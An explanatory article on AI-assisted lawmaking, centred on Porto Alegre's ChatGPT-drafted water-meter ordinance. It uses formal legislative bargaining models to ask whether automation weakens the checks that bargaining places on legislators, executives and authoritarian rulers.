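# AI-automated lawmaking and legislative bargaining as a check on power

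## Which steps of making a law can AI take over?

AI-automated lawmaking is the use of artificial intelligence to do parts of lawmaking, such as drafting text, forecasting its effects, sorting amendments, and checking new provisions against existing ones. Most of these systems are large language models like ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge quantities of text and produce new text in reply to instructions. About 88% of parliaments now report using AI, according to *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the Inter-Parliamentary Union's summary of its meeting with officials from 23 parliaments. The figure is preliminary, and the officials thought much of this use was informal and undeclared.

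Automating lawmaking matters for the distribution of power because passing a law has normally required agreement. Members of a legislature, who vote on laws, have different interests and trade votes, amendments and concessions until a proposal has enough support to pass. This legislative bargaining limits what any one member can do alone. People disagree about how automation affects that limit. Some think AI strengthens legislatures, while others think it strengthens the executive, which carries out laws and consists of the president or prime minister, the ministers and the agencies under them. AI may instead strengthen the system operator, meaning whichever vendor or government office chooses, configures, supplies data to or maintains the system.

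### The Porto Alegre ordinance

The first enacted law known to have been written by a chatbot came from Porto Alegre, a city of 1.3 million in southern Brazil. In June 2023, councillor Ramiro Rosário typed a 49-word prompt into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind today's. He asked for a bill to stop the city's water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. He also specified that the bill should originate in the legislature, since Brazilian law reserves some subjects for bills started by the executive. Fifteen seconds later he had eight articles and a justification. His six-person team would normally have needed several days, according to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*.

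The 36-member council passed the bill unanimously in October, the mayor signed it, and it took effect on 23 November. Six days later, Rosário told his colleagues where the text had come from. He told Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, that the bill would never have reached a vote if he had said so earlier. Some councillors felt duped, and one called for the law's repeal. The council's president spoke of a "dangerous precedent" but changed his mind almost at once.

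Porto Alegre City Council's drafting office revised the ChatGPT draft, contrary to press reports that the text went through unchanged. The council's file on the bill contains both versions. The draft's justification broke off mid-sentence because the model had reached its length limit, which the office noticed and Rosário had not. The office also turned the separate law into a new article of the city's 1987 law on water and sewage, replaced "property owner" with "user of the service", and deleted Article 7, which would have let the water department make further rules. It described these changes as spelling correction and better legislative technique.

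Rosário's instruction didn't mention deadlines or how careful residents had to be, but the model added provisions on both. The draft gave the department 30 days to replace a stolen meter and barred water charges for the unmetered period if it was late. It also made an exception that let the department bill a resident whose proven negligence had led to the theft. Both provisions are in the bill as filed (Rosário, 2023, *Projeto de Lei Complementar*). Rosário liked the deadline and kept it, but told a local outlet that the idea wasn't his. Councillors would normally argue about who pays in such cases, but here they voted for an answer that none of them had come up with.

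Rosário pointed out, in remarks translated in Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), that councillors commonly copy the wording of similar laws from other cities, so provisions that nobody local had thought up were entering Brazilian law long before ChatGPT. He also deliberately picked a dull subject so that the bill would pass, which makes the case weak evidence about any subject on which a council is divided.

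### Who controls each step

A proposal goes through roughly seven steps between idea and enforcement, and the constitution largely decides who controls each one. In a parliamentary system, such as Britain's, the government comes from the legislature and needs majority support there to stay in office. In a presidential system, such as that of the United States or Brazil, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, so neither can count on the other's support. In an authoritarian state, the ruler or ruling party does not face elections it might lose. The table gives the usual pattern, but real states depart from it. Brazilian presidents, for instance, have much more influence over the legislative timetable than American ones.

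| Step | Parliamentary system | Presidential system | Authoritarian state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | The government, through its majority | Legislative leaders and committee chairs; the president proposes and presses | The ruler or party leadership |
| Drafting | Government lawyers | Members' staff, the legislature's drafting office, agencies, lobby groups | Ministries and party offices |
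| Impact analysis | The ministry behind the bill | The legislature's own analysts for bills, agencies for their rules | Ministries, which may publish nothing |
| Amendment and bargaining | Ministers, their party's members and coalition partners, often before the bill appears | Committees, party leaders and the president | A small elite, mostly in private |
| Vote | Parliament, under party discipline | The legislature, then the president, who can veto | A legislature that rarely refuses, or no one if the ruler decrees |
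| Delegated rules | Ministers; parliament can usually only accept or reject | Agencies, usually after public comment; courts and the legislature can overturn them | The ruler and ministries |
| Review and enforcement | Courts and ministries | Courts, legislative committees and agencies | Ministries, police, and courts that seldom rule against the ruler |

### From the idea to the forecast

AI has so far affected agenda-setting less than any other step before the vote. The agenda setter is the person or body that decides which proposal comes to a vote. Rosário chose the subject of water meters himself, considering what his colleagues would accept. Ideas for laws were never scarce. In the US House of Representatives, lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bills. The office prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, and members introduced 10,564, according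 to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026). A system that suggested which laws to change would come closer to setting the agenda, and the United Arab Emirates has announced one.

AI does most in drafting. The best survey is by COSAC (2026), the conference of European affairs committees from EU parliaments, which had 36 responses from parliaments and chambers by February 2026. Eighteen used AI to draft or summarise documents, 16 for research and 14 for translation. The survey combined drafting and summarising, so it doesn't show how many used AI on the text of laws. Seventeen relied on commercial or other outside tools, and 12 had built at least one of their own. Officials at an Inter-Parliamentary Union meeting heard that one parliament's outside provider had switched off its model two weeks earlier, so staff had to find and test a replacement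 at short notice.

In the US House, congressional staffers and outside groups now send Legislative Counsel drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT. One person who has advised the office on the technology told Politico that its lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than they would spend writing from scratch. The drafts contain small mistakes with serious consequences, such as confusing a tax credit with a deduction or a grant, defining "state" in a way that excludes Washington DC and tribal nations, or citing the wrong statute. These reports come largely from unnamed people and concern whatever chatbot a staffer had available, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do under a skilled lawyer's direction. They are better evidence that people still need time to check drafts that AI writes.

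Politico found that neither chamber had voted on a bill known to be entirely AI-written, but one could have gone unnoticed. One staffer said that people who use AI tend not to talk about it, and Porto Alegre's council didn't know that AI had written a bill it voted on.

An impact analysis forecasts a proposed law's costs and benefits, and who will gain or lose. ChatGPT's justification for the water-meter bill included no such forecast. ChatGPT called the existing charge unfair and the new rule fair, but did not estimate how many meters thieves take or what replacements cost. The water department presumably had those numbers, but Rosário says it never replied when he asked for help.

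That imbalance is common in better-funded places too. When an EU proposal is complex, 29 of the parliaments and chambers that COSAC surveyed ask their own government for explanatory material. Only five used AI to analyse legislative proposals, which covers much more than forecasting their effects. So AI assists with this step in a few places, and a legislature with a capable model may still lack the data the model needs.

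In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Mauro Zamboni separates the "epistemic functions" of legislatures, which are gathering, organising, comparing and communicating knowledge, from legislative judgment, which belongs to people with democratic authority. The negligence exception in Porto Alegre is a problem for any plan to give AI all the knowledge work and keep only the judgment for members, because the exception came out of what looked like clerical work and determined who pays.

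### Bargaining and the vote

Parliaments use AI for tasks peripheral to bargaining. Both French chambers use it to sort and classify amendments, and the Italian Senate has a program called GEM that helps staff manage, edit and partly process them. The Italian Senate also worries that AI could be used for procedural obstruction, presumably because a member could generate thousands of amendments to stall a bill. Roberta Metsola, the European Parliament's president, accepted in November 2026 that AI can help draft amendments, but said members must stay personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

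None of these tools does the bargaining. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* argues that drafting is "rarely the bottleneck" in passing a law, because amending, negotiating and reaching agreement take much longer, even when only a few royals are involved.

AI makes drafting a law nearly effortless, but getting it past opponents remains about as hard as before, at least as long as people do the negotiating. A councillor could use a chatbot to draft a complete tax code in a morning, but the draft wouldn't change what anyone owes. Because a law also binds people who dislike it, its supporters must either win over opponents, by changing the text or giving them something they want elsewhere, or find enough votes without them. If they can do neither, the status quo (the policy already in force) remains.

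Porto Alegre's ordinance passed without bargaining because no one on the council opposed it. The water department lost money from it but had no vote. The mayor, who heads the city's executive, could have objected on the department's behalf but signed it.

Humans still cast the vote, and the vote matters more to whether a text is law than authorship does. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) ask whether a text can be law if nobody intended its words. They distinguish AI as a research aid to a human drafter, AI that writes the text from a human's prompt (as in Porto Alegre), and AI that makes law with no human prompting, which they think is remote. Many legal philosophers hold that law requires an author with intentions, which would make the legal status of the 30-day clause puzzling. Rabanos and Spaić reply that a text can count as law if it has gone through the recognised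 procedure and the community then uses it as law. On this account, the 36 votes and the mayor's signature made the ordinance, and it makes little difference who or what wrote it. Their argument doesn't settle whether councillors who don't know a text's origin have agreed to it in the way we'd want.

### Delegated rules, review and enforcement

Most of the rules people live under never go through bargaining of this kind. Delegated legislation consists of binding rules that ministers or agencies make under powers a legislature has granted them. According to the Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation*, the case for it is that Parliament lacks the time and capacity to legislate at the pace and level of detail modern government needs, so it sets the framework in an Act and leaves ministers to fill it in. Most of the United Kingdom's general public law is made this way. Parliament can almost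 never amend these instruments, only accept or reject them, which legislative scholars call a closed rule. It hardly ever rejects them: the two Houses turned down 16 between 1950 and June 2022, and the House of Commons has turned down none since 1979.

When ministers make rules under an existing Act, writing the text comes much closer to making law, because the legislature gave its agreement when it passed that Act, sometimes decades ago. A minister who can write rules faster can therefore make more law, within the Act's limits. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with AI (Kolt 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*). The deleted Article 7 in Porto Alegre would have created a small power of the same type. A chatbot had added it unasked, perhaps because so many laws have such a clause, and an office that was nominally tidying the prose removed it.

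After a law is enacted, courts interpret it and legislatures or agencies revise it. AI assists with both. Some American federal judges have used it to research case law and draft opinions. Ohio began using AI to revise its administrative code in 2020, and its then lieutenant governor credits it with helping to remove 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation, although that count doesn't show whether the right words were removed. Courts may also find clauses written by AI hard to interpret. A judge who wants to know what "negligence" was meant to cover in the water-meter ordinance can consult only the councillors who approved the wording, because no person drafted it.

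Enforcement has fewer current examples of AI use than the earlier steps, and more forecasts. Kolt expects AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to look for benefit fraud, tax evasion and traffic offences, and in time perhaps to decide which laws to enforce and against whom. Officials now catch only some violations because they have limited time, and legislators know this when they vote. If agents later catch nearly everything, members who accepted a strict rule expecting officials to apply it loosely will have agreed to something harsher than they thought.

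## How does having to bargain over a law restrain power?

Unlike the Porto Alegre ordinance, most bills have opponents, and economists and political scientists have modelled how much a sponsor must offer to win the missing votes. The amount depends mainly on who may propose and amend, whose agreement the law needs, and what happens if the proposal fails. These models assume that legislators know what they want and vote for whatever brings them closer to it. They leave out persuasion and loyalty, so they are better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

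### One proposal, yes or no

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the simplest model. Many American towns and school districts hold referendums on their budgets. An official such as a school superintendent (the agenda setter) proposes a figure, and residents can only accept or reject it (a closed rule). If they reject it, the status quo stays in force.

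The same logic works in a legislature. Suppose members are deciding how much to spend on a programme, on a scale from 0 to 100. Spending is now 20, and the setter wants 100. One member has the deciding vote. She wants 50 and dislikes spending above that as much as spending the same amount below it. Current spending is 30 below her preferred level, so she will accept anything up to 30 above that level. The setter proposes 80 and she votes yes, since Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent members vote for the proposal.

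The setter had to give up 20 points to get her vote, but she is no better off, because 80 is exactly as bad for her as 20. Under a closed rule, the power to vote no protects a member from ending up worse off, but the setter keeps all the benefit of the change.

Her protection also depends on the status quo. If spending stood at 40, she would accept at most 60, but if it stood at 0, she would accept as much as 100. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one, although a cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition. Oregon offered a possible test, because state law tied each school district's fallback budget to its 1916 tax base. Many districts had a tiny base and faced a fallback of zero, and the model predicts that they would approve bigger school budgets than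 districts with a large base. Romer and Rosenthal also reach the odd conclusion that voters can be better off when an official may raise some money without asking them, because a no vote then has milder consequences.

In their model the law fixes the status quo, so the setter can't change it, but governments sometimes can. If a minister cut the programme from 20 to 0 by regulation before the vote, the deciding member would accept 100.

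### Dividing a sum

Legislators also decide who gets what. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models n members dividing a fixed sum among their districts. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, which passes if a simple majority votes for it. If it fails, the next proposer is also chosen at random, and the sum loses some of its value. The discount factor δ (delta) is the share of the value that remains after each failed proposal, so the sum halves each time at δ = 0.5 and keeps its full value at δ = 1.

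A member who votes no has the same chance as everyone else of making the next proposal. She can therefore expect 1/n of the sum on average, which is worth δ/n to her today, so she will accept an offer of that amount. Under a closed rule, the proposer offers that amount to (n − 1)/2 colleagues, just enough for a majority, and nothing to the rest. He keeps 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n) of the sum. If δ = 1 and there are three members, he gives a third to one colleague and keeps two-thirds. With the same δ and 51 members, he keeps 51%, 25 colleagues get about 2% each, and the other 25 get nothing.

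Bargaining stops the proposer from taking everything, but it protects only the members whose votes he needs. That protection exists only because other members might propose next. If the same person always made the proposals, his colleagues would gain nothing by waiting, so they would accept next to nothing and he would keep almost the whole sum.

Under an open rule, members can also amend proposals, which gives them more bargaining power. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, revised Baron and Ferejohn's analysis of this rule. In their game, a lottery picks another member after each proposal. That member either endorses the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or replaces it with their own. The proposer must therefore offer some colleagues enough that they would rather endorse the proposal than replace it. With 51 members and δ close to 1, the proposer keeps 27%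 of the total, seven colleagues get about 5% each, 18 get about 2% each, and 25 still get nothing. Agreement takes about six extra rounds on average, because only seven of the 50 possible amenders would endorse the proposal.

The extra rounds do no harm if delay doesn't shrink the sum. If each one halves it, an average of four cuts the sum's expected value to a third. Before the lottery, every member can therefore expect to do better under the closed rule than under the open rule, including those who won't get to propose.

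In laboratory experiments, proposers keep much less than the formula predicts. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) had groups of five students divide $25 with δ = 0.8. The formula gives the proposer $17 under a closed rule. In the divisions that passed, proposers averaged $8.30 under the closed rule and $6.21 under the open one. The groups rejected the first proposal in only 2 of 55 closed-rule games, while 14 of 55 open-rule games went past the first round. Both differences between the rules were in the direction the theory predicts.

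*The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment of this kind up to 2018. Bare-majority coalitions were the most common result, and proposers asked for more than they offered others. Participants also retaliated against people whose proposals had failed. The formula doesn't account for this retaliation, which may deter greedy offers.

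### More people who can say no

In some political systems, policy can change only if several people or bodies agree. Tsebelis calls each of them a veto player in *Veto Players* (2002). In the United States they are the House, the Senate and the president, and in much of western Europe they are the parties in a governing coalition. The set of policies that all veto players prefer to the status quo, called the "winset", shrinks as their number grows or their preferences move further apart.

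In the spending example, the deciding member would accept anything from 20 to 80. If a president whose ideal is 30 can veto the result, she will accept nothing above 40, so the setter can get only 40. If her ideal were 20, nothing would pass. Agenda-setting power therefore matters less as change gets harder, and when no change can pass, it doesn't matter who controls the agenda.

At the other end, one person decides alone. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, points out that policy then follows that person's preferences, which in the example means spending of 100. Few real rulers are that free, and many authoritarian ones keep a legislature and share some power with other members of the elite. Tsebelis also counts Britain under a single-party government as having one veto player, so any bargaining that restrains such a government has to happen mostly inside its own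 party.

### If the setter can predict the vote

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows what voters want. Real setters often have to guess, which benefits members. Suppose spending is now 20, and the setter thinks the deciding member's ideal is equally likely to be 40 or 50. She would accept up to 60 if her ideal is 40, and up to 80 if it is 50. A proposal of 80 would pass half the time and otherwise leave spending at 20, for an average of 50. A proposal of 60 would pass for certain, so he proposes 60. If her ideal is 50, spending ends up only 10 away from it, compared with 30 under the status quo.

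If an AI system predicted the member's ideal perfectly, the proposer could offer 60 when her ideal is 40 and 80 when it is 50. His average result would rise from 60 to 70. A member whose ideal is 50 would lose all her gain over the status quo, because she had that gain only while he was unsure of her ideal.

Prediction doesn't always hurt the member, though. If the setter were more than two-thirds sure that her ideal was 50, he would propose 80, and the bill would sometimes fail. With a good prediction, he would know when to propose 60 instead, so bills that now fail would pass and leave her no better or worse off. A president with an ideal of 30 also makes this prediction useless to the setter, who has to propose 40 whichever ideal the member has.

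The experiment by Frechette and colleagues suggests that uncertainty protects real people too. The formula puts the price of a vote at $4. Under the closed rule, participants voted for about 69% of offers between $4 and $4.99 and about 96% of offers of $5 or more. A proposer who couldn't tell which colleagues would accept $4 had good reason to offer more, whereas one who could tell might have kept the difference.

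It isn't clear how well AI could do this with real legislators. A voting record shows which side a member took, but rarely how close she came to taking the other. Members also have reasons to mislead. In "The Costs of Decision-Making," a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) available on Econlib, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that each side in a bargain hides its true preferences to get a larger share. Bluffing gets harder if the other side's forecasts are good. Under a closed rule, a member can't benefit from forecasting what the setter most wants, because she can only vote yes or no.

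Knowing who will make the next proposal can matter even more than knowing what members want. In *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019) proved that if members can rule out enough of their colleagues as the next proposer, the first proposer takes everything, however patient or cautious the members are. Suppose A, B and C are dividing a sum and everyone knows that B will propose next if A's proposal fails. C expects B to leave her with nothing, because B will be able to win a vote for almost nothing, as A can now. She therefore accepts almost nothing from A, and hers is the only other vote A needs. Ali and colleagues warn that procedures adopted for transparency may worsen the imbalance of power. Forecasts of who will chair a committee or control the timetable might have the same effect.

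A proposer still has to work out which partner is weak, and people aren't always good at it. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2019, *Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining*) found that participants could spot weak partners in simple settings but did less well as the bargaining became more complex. That difficulty gives weak members modest protection, which they would lose if software identified them for the proposer.

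### If anyone can write a counter-draft

The same technology helps the deciding member if she or her allies can use it to write amendments. Under an open rule, someone can propose replacing 80 with 50. The deciding member and everyone who wants less than she does form a majority for 50. No later amendment can then raise or lower the figure, because she would vote against it along with everyone who wants to go in the opposite direction. The table shows the level of spending under each arrangement.

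| Arrangement | Deciding member's ideal is 40 | Deciding member's ideal is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The setter decides alone | 100 | 100 |
| Closed rule, setter unsure of her ideal | 60 | 60 |
| Closed rule, setter predicts it perfectly | 60 | 80 |
| Closed rule, perfect prediction, and a president with an ideal of 30 who can veto | 40 | 40 |
| Open rule, anyone can write a counter-draft | 40 | 50 |

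Romer and Rosenthal trace the agenda setter's power to what they call barriers to entry. Voters can't hold out for something better if nobody can offer it. The rules may reserve the right to propose, or alternatives may be expensive to produce, as in Romer and Rosenthal's example of Californian ballot initiatives. AI can lower the expense, but it doesn't change the rules. A British MP could use it to get an excellent rewrite of a minister's regulations within minutes and would still have to accept or reject the minister's version.

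Even an open rule doesn't restrain a setter who keeps the subject off the floor. If spending stood at 60, an open vote would bring it down to 50, so a setter who wanted 100 would avoid holding one.

Spending on one programme is also an easy case, because everyone's preferences lie along a single line. Tsebelis describes three parties, none with a majority, that decide the defence and social security budgets together. Unless the parties' ideal budgets fall on a straight line, some alternative can always beat the status quo. If AI makes counter-drafts quick to write, amendments could then continue until somebody ends the process, which returns power to whoever controls the timetable. A chamber can also respond to too many amendments by restricting the right to propose them. Frechette and colleagues noted in 2002, long before AI could draft amendments in seconds, that restrictive rules had become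 much more common in the US Congress.

Choosing the order of votes also gives the setter some power. According to the literature reviewed in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, this influence is nearly dictatorial if members simply vote for the option they prefer at each step. Members who look ahead to later votes can reduce it considerably, but the article shows that it grows again once one counts all the types of agenda that parliamentary practice allows. AI could help members look ahead, and it could also help the setter search for a favourable order.

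### Is drafting the bottleneck?

The United Arab Emirates promised to issue laws up to 70% faster with AI. Sanders and Schneier replied on Schneier on Security that drafting is "rarely the bottleneck." The closed-rule model supports their argument. Drafting takes no time or effort in that model, but the setter still gets only 80 because he needs the deciding member's consent. Writing the bill faster wouldn't get him any closer to 100.

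Amendments are a harder case for their argument. Britz and Gersbach count the time it takes to write legally sound text as part of the cost of each round of bargaining. If AI shortened that time, δ would move closer to 1. In their 51-member example, raising δ from 0.5 to nearly 1 cuts the proposer's share from 76% to 51% under a closed rule, and from 47% to 27% under an open one. The higher δ also makes the open rule far less wasteful. The number of extra rounds still rises from four to about six, because members who prefer their own version to the proposed one cause the delay.

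Easier drafting should therefore help ordinary members, but probably not by much. Britz and Gersbach's example of slow bargaining is the formation of German governments, which has taken between one and about six months since reunification. Legal drafting can hardly account for most of that time.

The objection doesn't apply to prediction, because finding out the lowest offer a member will accept is part of bargaining. It also leaves out the danger of complexity, which Sanders and Schneier raise themselves. AI could write separate provisions for thousands of special cases, and whoever directs it could hide favours among them. The political scientist Amy McKay calls such provisions "microlegislation", meaning loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect. They undo the guarantee that a closed rule gives the deciding member. If her ideal is 40 and she votes for a bill that looks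 like 60 but is really 80 once its exceptions apply, she ends up 40 away from her ideal, compared with 20 under the status quo.

Special cases also have a legitimate use in bargaining. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the proposer can give each colleague exactly enough to win their vote, but real laws are less precise and often benefit people whose votes the sponsor didn't need. Precise exceptions would let a sponsor win a majority while giving away less.

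Easily produced drafts also take up the time of the people who check them. Romer and Rosenthal worried that 1970s proposals to make Congress review every federal programme from zero at least every five years would swamp committees. Committees might then become lax, and agencies could use the threat of a zero budget to get more money. Large numbers of AI drafts could do similar damage without any change in the rules, because members who run out of time to read bills can in effect only vote yes or no.

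### What bargaining costs

Bargaining takes time and can produce bad laws, so some people will welcome any technology that lets governments avoid it. Buchanan and Tullock set out the trade-off in another chapter of their book, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available on Econlib. They ask which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they'll be on. External costs, the harm that other people's decisions do to you, fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero when everyone must. Decision costs, the time and effort needed to reach agreement, rise with the number who must agree, and very steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

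Suppose K members of a hypothetical 100-member chamber must agree to pass a law, with external costs of (100 − K)²/100 and decision costs of two-thirds of K²/100. The total is smallest at K = 60, where it is 16 + 24 = 40. If AI halves the decision costs, perhaps because software does some of the haggling, the smallest total is 25, at K = 75. Easier bargaining is therefore a reason to require wider agreement, while a government that uses AI to avoid bargaining does the opposite.

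AI may not make bargaining easier where it is hardest, which is when everyone must agree. Each member can then withhold consent that the others need, and the stubborn ones get the best terms. Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where the owners of 20% of nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. This is much easier for an applicant than a rule that lets any single owner block it, because the applicant can turn to other owners if one refuses.

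Buchanan and Tullock argue that people's interests differ, so a policy that is best on average can still seriously harm some of them, who will want a say. They concede that dictatorship would be the best rule if all that mattered were the time and effort of reaching a decision, and that democratic institutions would look needlessly cumbersome if the public interest were easy to identify and everyone pursued it. A government with a confident AI forecast of the best policy might see them that way, but the argument about differing interests would still apply.

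Giving people a say doesn't guarantee sensible laws, and pork-barrel spending is the standard example. Suppose three districts split the cost of two projects equally. Each project costs 135 and is worth 100 to the district that gets it. The total cost is 270, or 90 for each district. The two districts with projects gain 10 each and outvote the third, which loses 90. The law passes even though it leaves the three districts 70 worse off in total. Frechette and colleagues cite work in which David Baron argues that open rules, which allow amendments, limit this kind of waste better than closed ones do, so making amendments easier might help.

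Narrow interests can also capture the process, because the people who care most about a subject tend to seek control of its agenda. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that elected school boards may consist largely of people with an unusually strong interest in schools, since others won't spend the time and money to win a seat. In legislatures, members often sit on the committees whose decisions benefit them most.

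The most serious objection to veto players is that they let a minority rule by blocking change. Whether that is bad depends on the status quo. Tsebelis, who takes no side, says the ability to change policy quickly would have been good in pre-revolutionary France and in South Africa under minority rule, but thinks stability may be better where civil rights are established.

Gridlock can also weaken the legislature. Tsebelis argues that when veto players can't agree on change, parliamentary governments tend to fall and presidential systems risk giving way to military rule. Bureaucrats and judges become more active and independent, because they know the legislature will struggle to pass a law overruling them. As long as legislators remain divided, these officials can make policy without bargaining with anyone.

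## Why do authoritarian rulers keep legislatures, and could AI replace them?

Rulers who face no election they might lose could in principle do without a legislature, yet most keep one. More than three-quarters of countries had a legislature by 1950 and more than nine-tenths by 1990, according to *Contested or established?* (Wilson and Woldense, 2019). Almost every country has one now. Many legislatures seldom refuse the government anything. In March 2025 China's National People's Congress approved the government's annual work report by 2,882 votes to 1, with one abstention (NPC Observer, 2025). Political scientists use the term "rubber-stamp legislature" for one that approves whatever the executive sends it without change.

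Research since about 2000 suggests that authoritarian rulers get much more from legislatures than approval of their decisions. If approval were all they got, an AI system that drafted laws and forecast their effects could replace a legislature without removing a check on power. A legislature can also help rulers buy off rivals, reassure allies, learn what the public resents, reward loyalists and settle quarrels between ministries. AI could do some of this work, but the rest depends on people who have some power of their own, and software can't replace them.

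### What the members can do

Wilson and Woldense's evidence comes from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which has collected judgments from more than 3,000 experts about how each country's institutions work. For each year from 1900 to 2017, they counted how many of 16 possible powers the legislature held in each of 181 countries. Six are legal powers, such as approving treaties, and ten concern practice, such as whether the legislature would probably investigate an executive that broke the constitution. They then sorted the yearly counts into three equal groups by how democratic the country's elections were that year.

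| Group | Average number of powers, out of 16 | Powers that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Least democratic third | 3.7 | Passing laws in practice, introducing bills, surviving an attempt to dissolve it |
| Middle third | 6.3 | A legal right to pass laws, approving wars and treaties |
| Most democratic third | 9.9 | Controlling its own funds, questioning and investigating the executive |

Standard classifications treat all regimes in the lower two thirds as non-democracies. The middle third includes many hybrid regimes, which hold elections and have a legislature but tilt both heavily towards those in power. The number of powers that legislatures hold also varies enormously below the middle of the democracy scale, and some undemocratic rulers have a legislature with most of the listed powers. This count is a rough guide because it gives the right to grant pardons the same weight as the ability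 to investigate a president.

Legislatures usually gain or lose these powers one at a time. Of the 1,230 year-to-year changes in the number of powers, 987 involved a single power. Losses were more gradual than gains, with 86% of losses removing one power and 76% of gains adding one. Based on this record, a ruler who came to rely on AI would be more likely to let a legislature's powers lapse than to abolish it.

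Most authoritarian legislatures lack the means to write policy. Williamson and Magaloni's *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes* (2020) uses V-Dem data on authoritarian regimes that had an active legislature between 1946 and 2010. The law required the legislature to vote on new legislation in more than 80% of the years examined, and rulers always or usually respected such requirements in more than 90%. But legislators had paid policy staff in just under a third of those years, and strong committees that shaped policy were rare. Typically, a law needs the legislature's approval, but somebody else writes it. AI is best at drafting, which these legislators hardly do, so automating it takes little from them directly, and what happens between drafting and approval matters more.

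### Buying off rivals and rewarding loyalists

The political scientist Jennifer Gandhi argues that rulers use these legislatures to co-opt opponents who are strong enough to cause trouble. Offering them seats and some influence over policy gives them a reason to work within the regime instead of against it. Gandhi, in a 2008 book, and Joseph Wright, in an article the same year, found that authoritarian countries with legislatures had higher economic growth and investment than those without, which would be consistent with rulers having made real concessions.

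There is less direct evidence of concessions on policy. Williamson and Magaloni cite Ellen Lust-Okar's study of Jordan, where many policy areas were off-limits to members of parliament, and work on Russia's regional legislatures by Ora John Reuter and Graeme Robertson, who concluded that the regime won people over by sharing out spoils. Some members gain a lot from their seats. Over 500 of the nearly 3,000 deputies in China's congress ran companies, according to Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*. It is hard to measure what a seat was worth to a company because the party may choose the bosses of firms that are already successful. Truex therefore weighted other companies so that, as a group, their finances before the 2008–2012 congress resembled those of the deputies' companies, and then compared the two groups over time.

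A seat was worth about 1.5 percentage points of extra returns a year and 3 to 4 points of operating profit margin, or 3 to 4 million yuan a year for a company with sales of 100 million yuan. Truex attributes most of this to the reputation that comes with the position, not necessarily to influence over policy. The method can't rule out that the party picked companies it already meant to favour, since financial records wouldn't show that.

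AI could let rulers co-opt rivals with smaller concessions. A ruler with good forecasts could work out which group was closest to open opposition and how small a concession would keep it quiet, just as the agenda setter in the spending example could propose 80 instead of 60 once he knew the deciding member's ideal. But the ruler would still have to give the group something it valued. Legislative seats impress banks and customers because the party gives out few of them, and a forecasting system can't confer that status. Rulers could always hand out other honours instead, so AI doesn't make the legislature any more or less necessary for co-optation.

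### Making promises that allies believe

Nobody can hold an authoritarian ruler to the promises he makes his allies. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that institutions such as parties, legislatures and advisory councils help, because dictatorships are secretive and regular meetings make it easier for allies to see whether the ruler is keeping the bargain. They add that power-sharing lasts only if the allies could credibly rebel.

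A made-up example shows why both parts matter. Suppose a ruler promises an ally 30 of the regime's 100 units of income, but the ally gets only 10 if the ruler cheats. Backing a coup is worth 20 to the ally on average, allowing for the chance of failure. He would stay loyal if he knew he was getting 30 and rebel if he knew he was getting 10. When he can't see the accounts, he has to guess. If he puts the chance of cheating at p, loyalty is worth 30 − 20p to him, so he rebels once p passes one half.

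That is bad for both the ruler and his ally. An honest ruler can be overthrown because of a rumour, and a dishonest one can steal safely as long as the ally thinks the chance that he is cheating is below one half. A legislature that reviews the budget every year lets the ally see whether the ruler is cheating. A ruler who expects to lose more from a coup than the 20 he would gain by cheating then keeps his word, and the ally has no reason to move against him.

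Now suppose the army has become so loyal to the ruler that a coup is worth only 5 to the ally. The ally stays even if the ruler openly cheats him, because staying is still worth 10. The legislature still meets and the accounts are still open, but they no longer protect him.

AI could supply the information in this example. An auditing system that the allies controlled jointly might track the regime's money better than a few hundred part-time legislators do. A forecast of what the ruler will probably do is less useful, since he can change his mind after reading it. Neither tool gives the allies a rebellion worth 20. If the ruler also uses AI to watch his officers and detect plots, the value of rebellion may fall to 5, and his promises then depend on his goodwill. Much therefore depends on who operates the auditing system, because allies who see only what the ruler's staff choose to show them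 would again have to guess.

Faster lawmaking should also make a ruler's policy concessions less valuable to his allies. Williamson and Magaloni point out that allies can protect money by moving it abroad, but the ruler can reverse a policy whenever he takes an interest in it. A slow procedure gives an ally who won a favourable law some warning before he loses it. If the ruler can have a replacement drafted overnight and approved within the month, the ally has less time to object.

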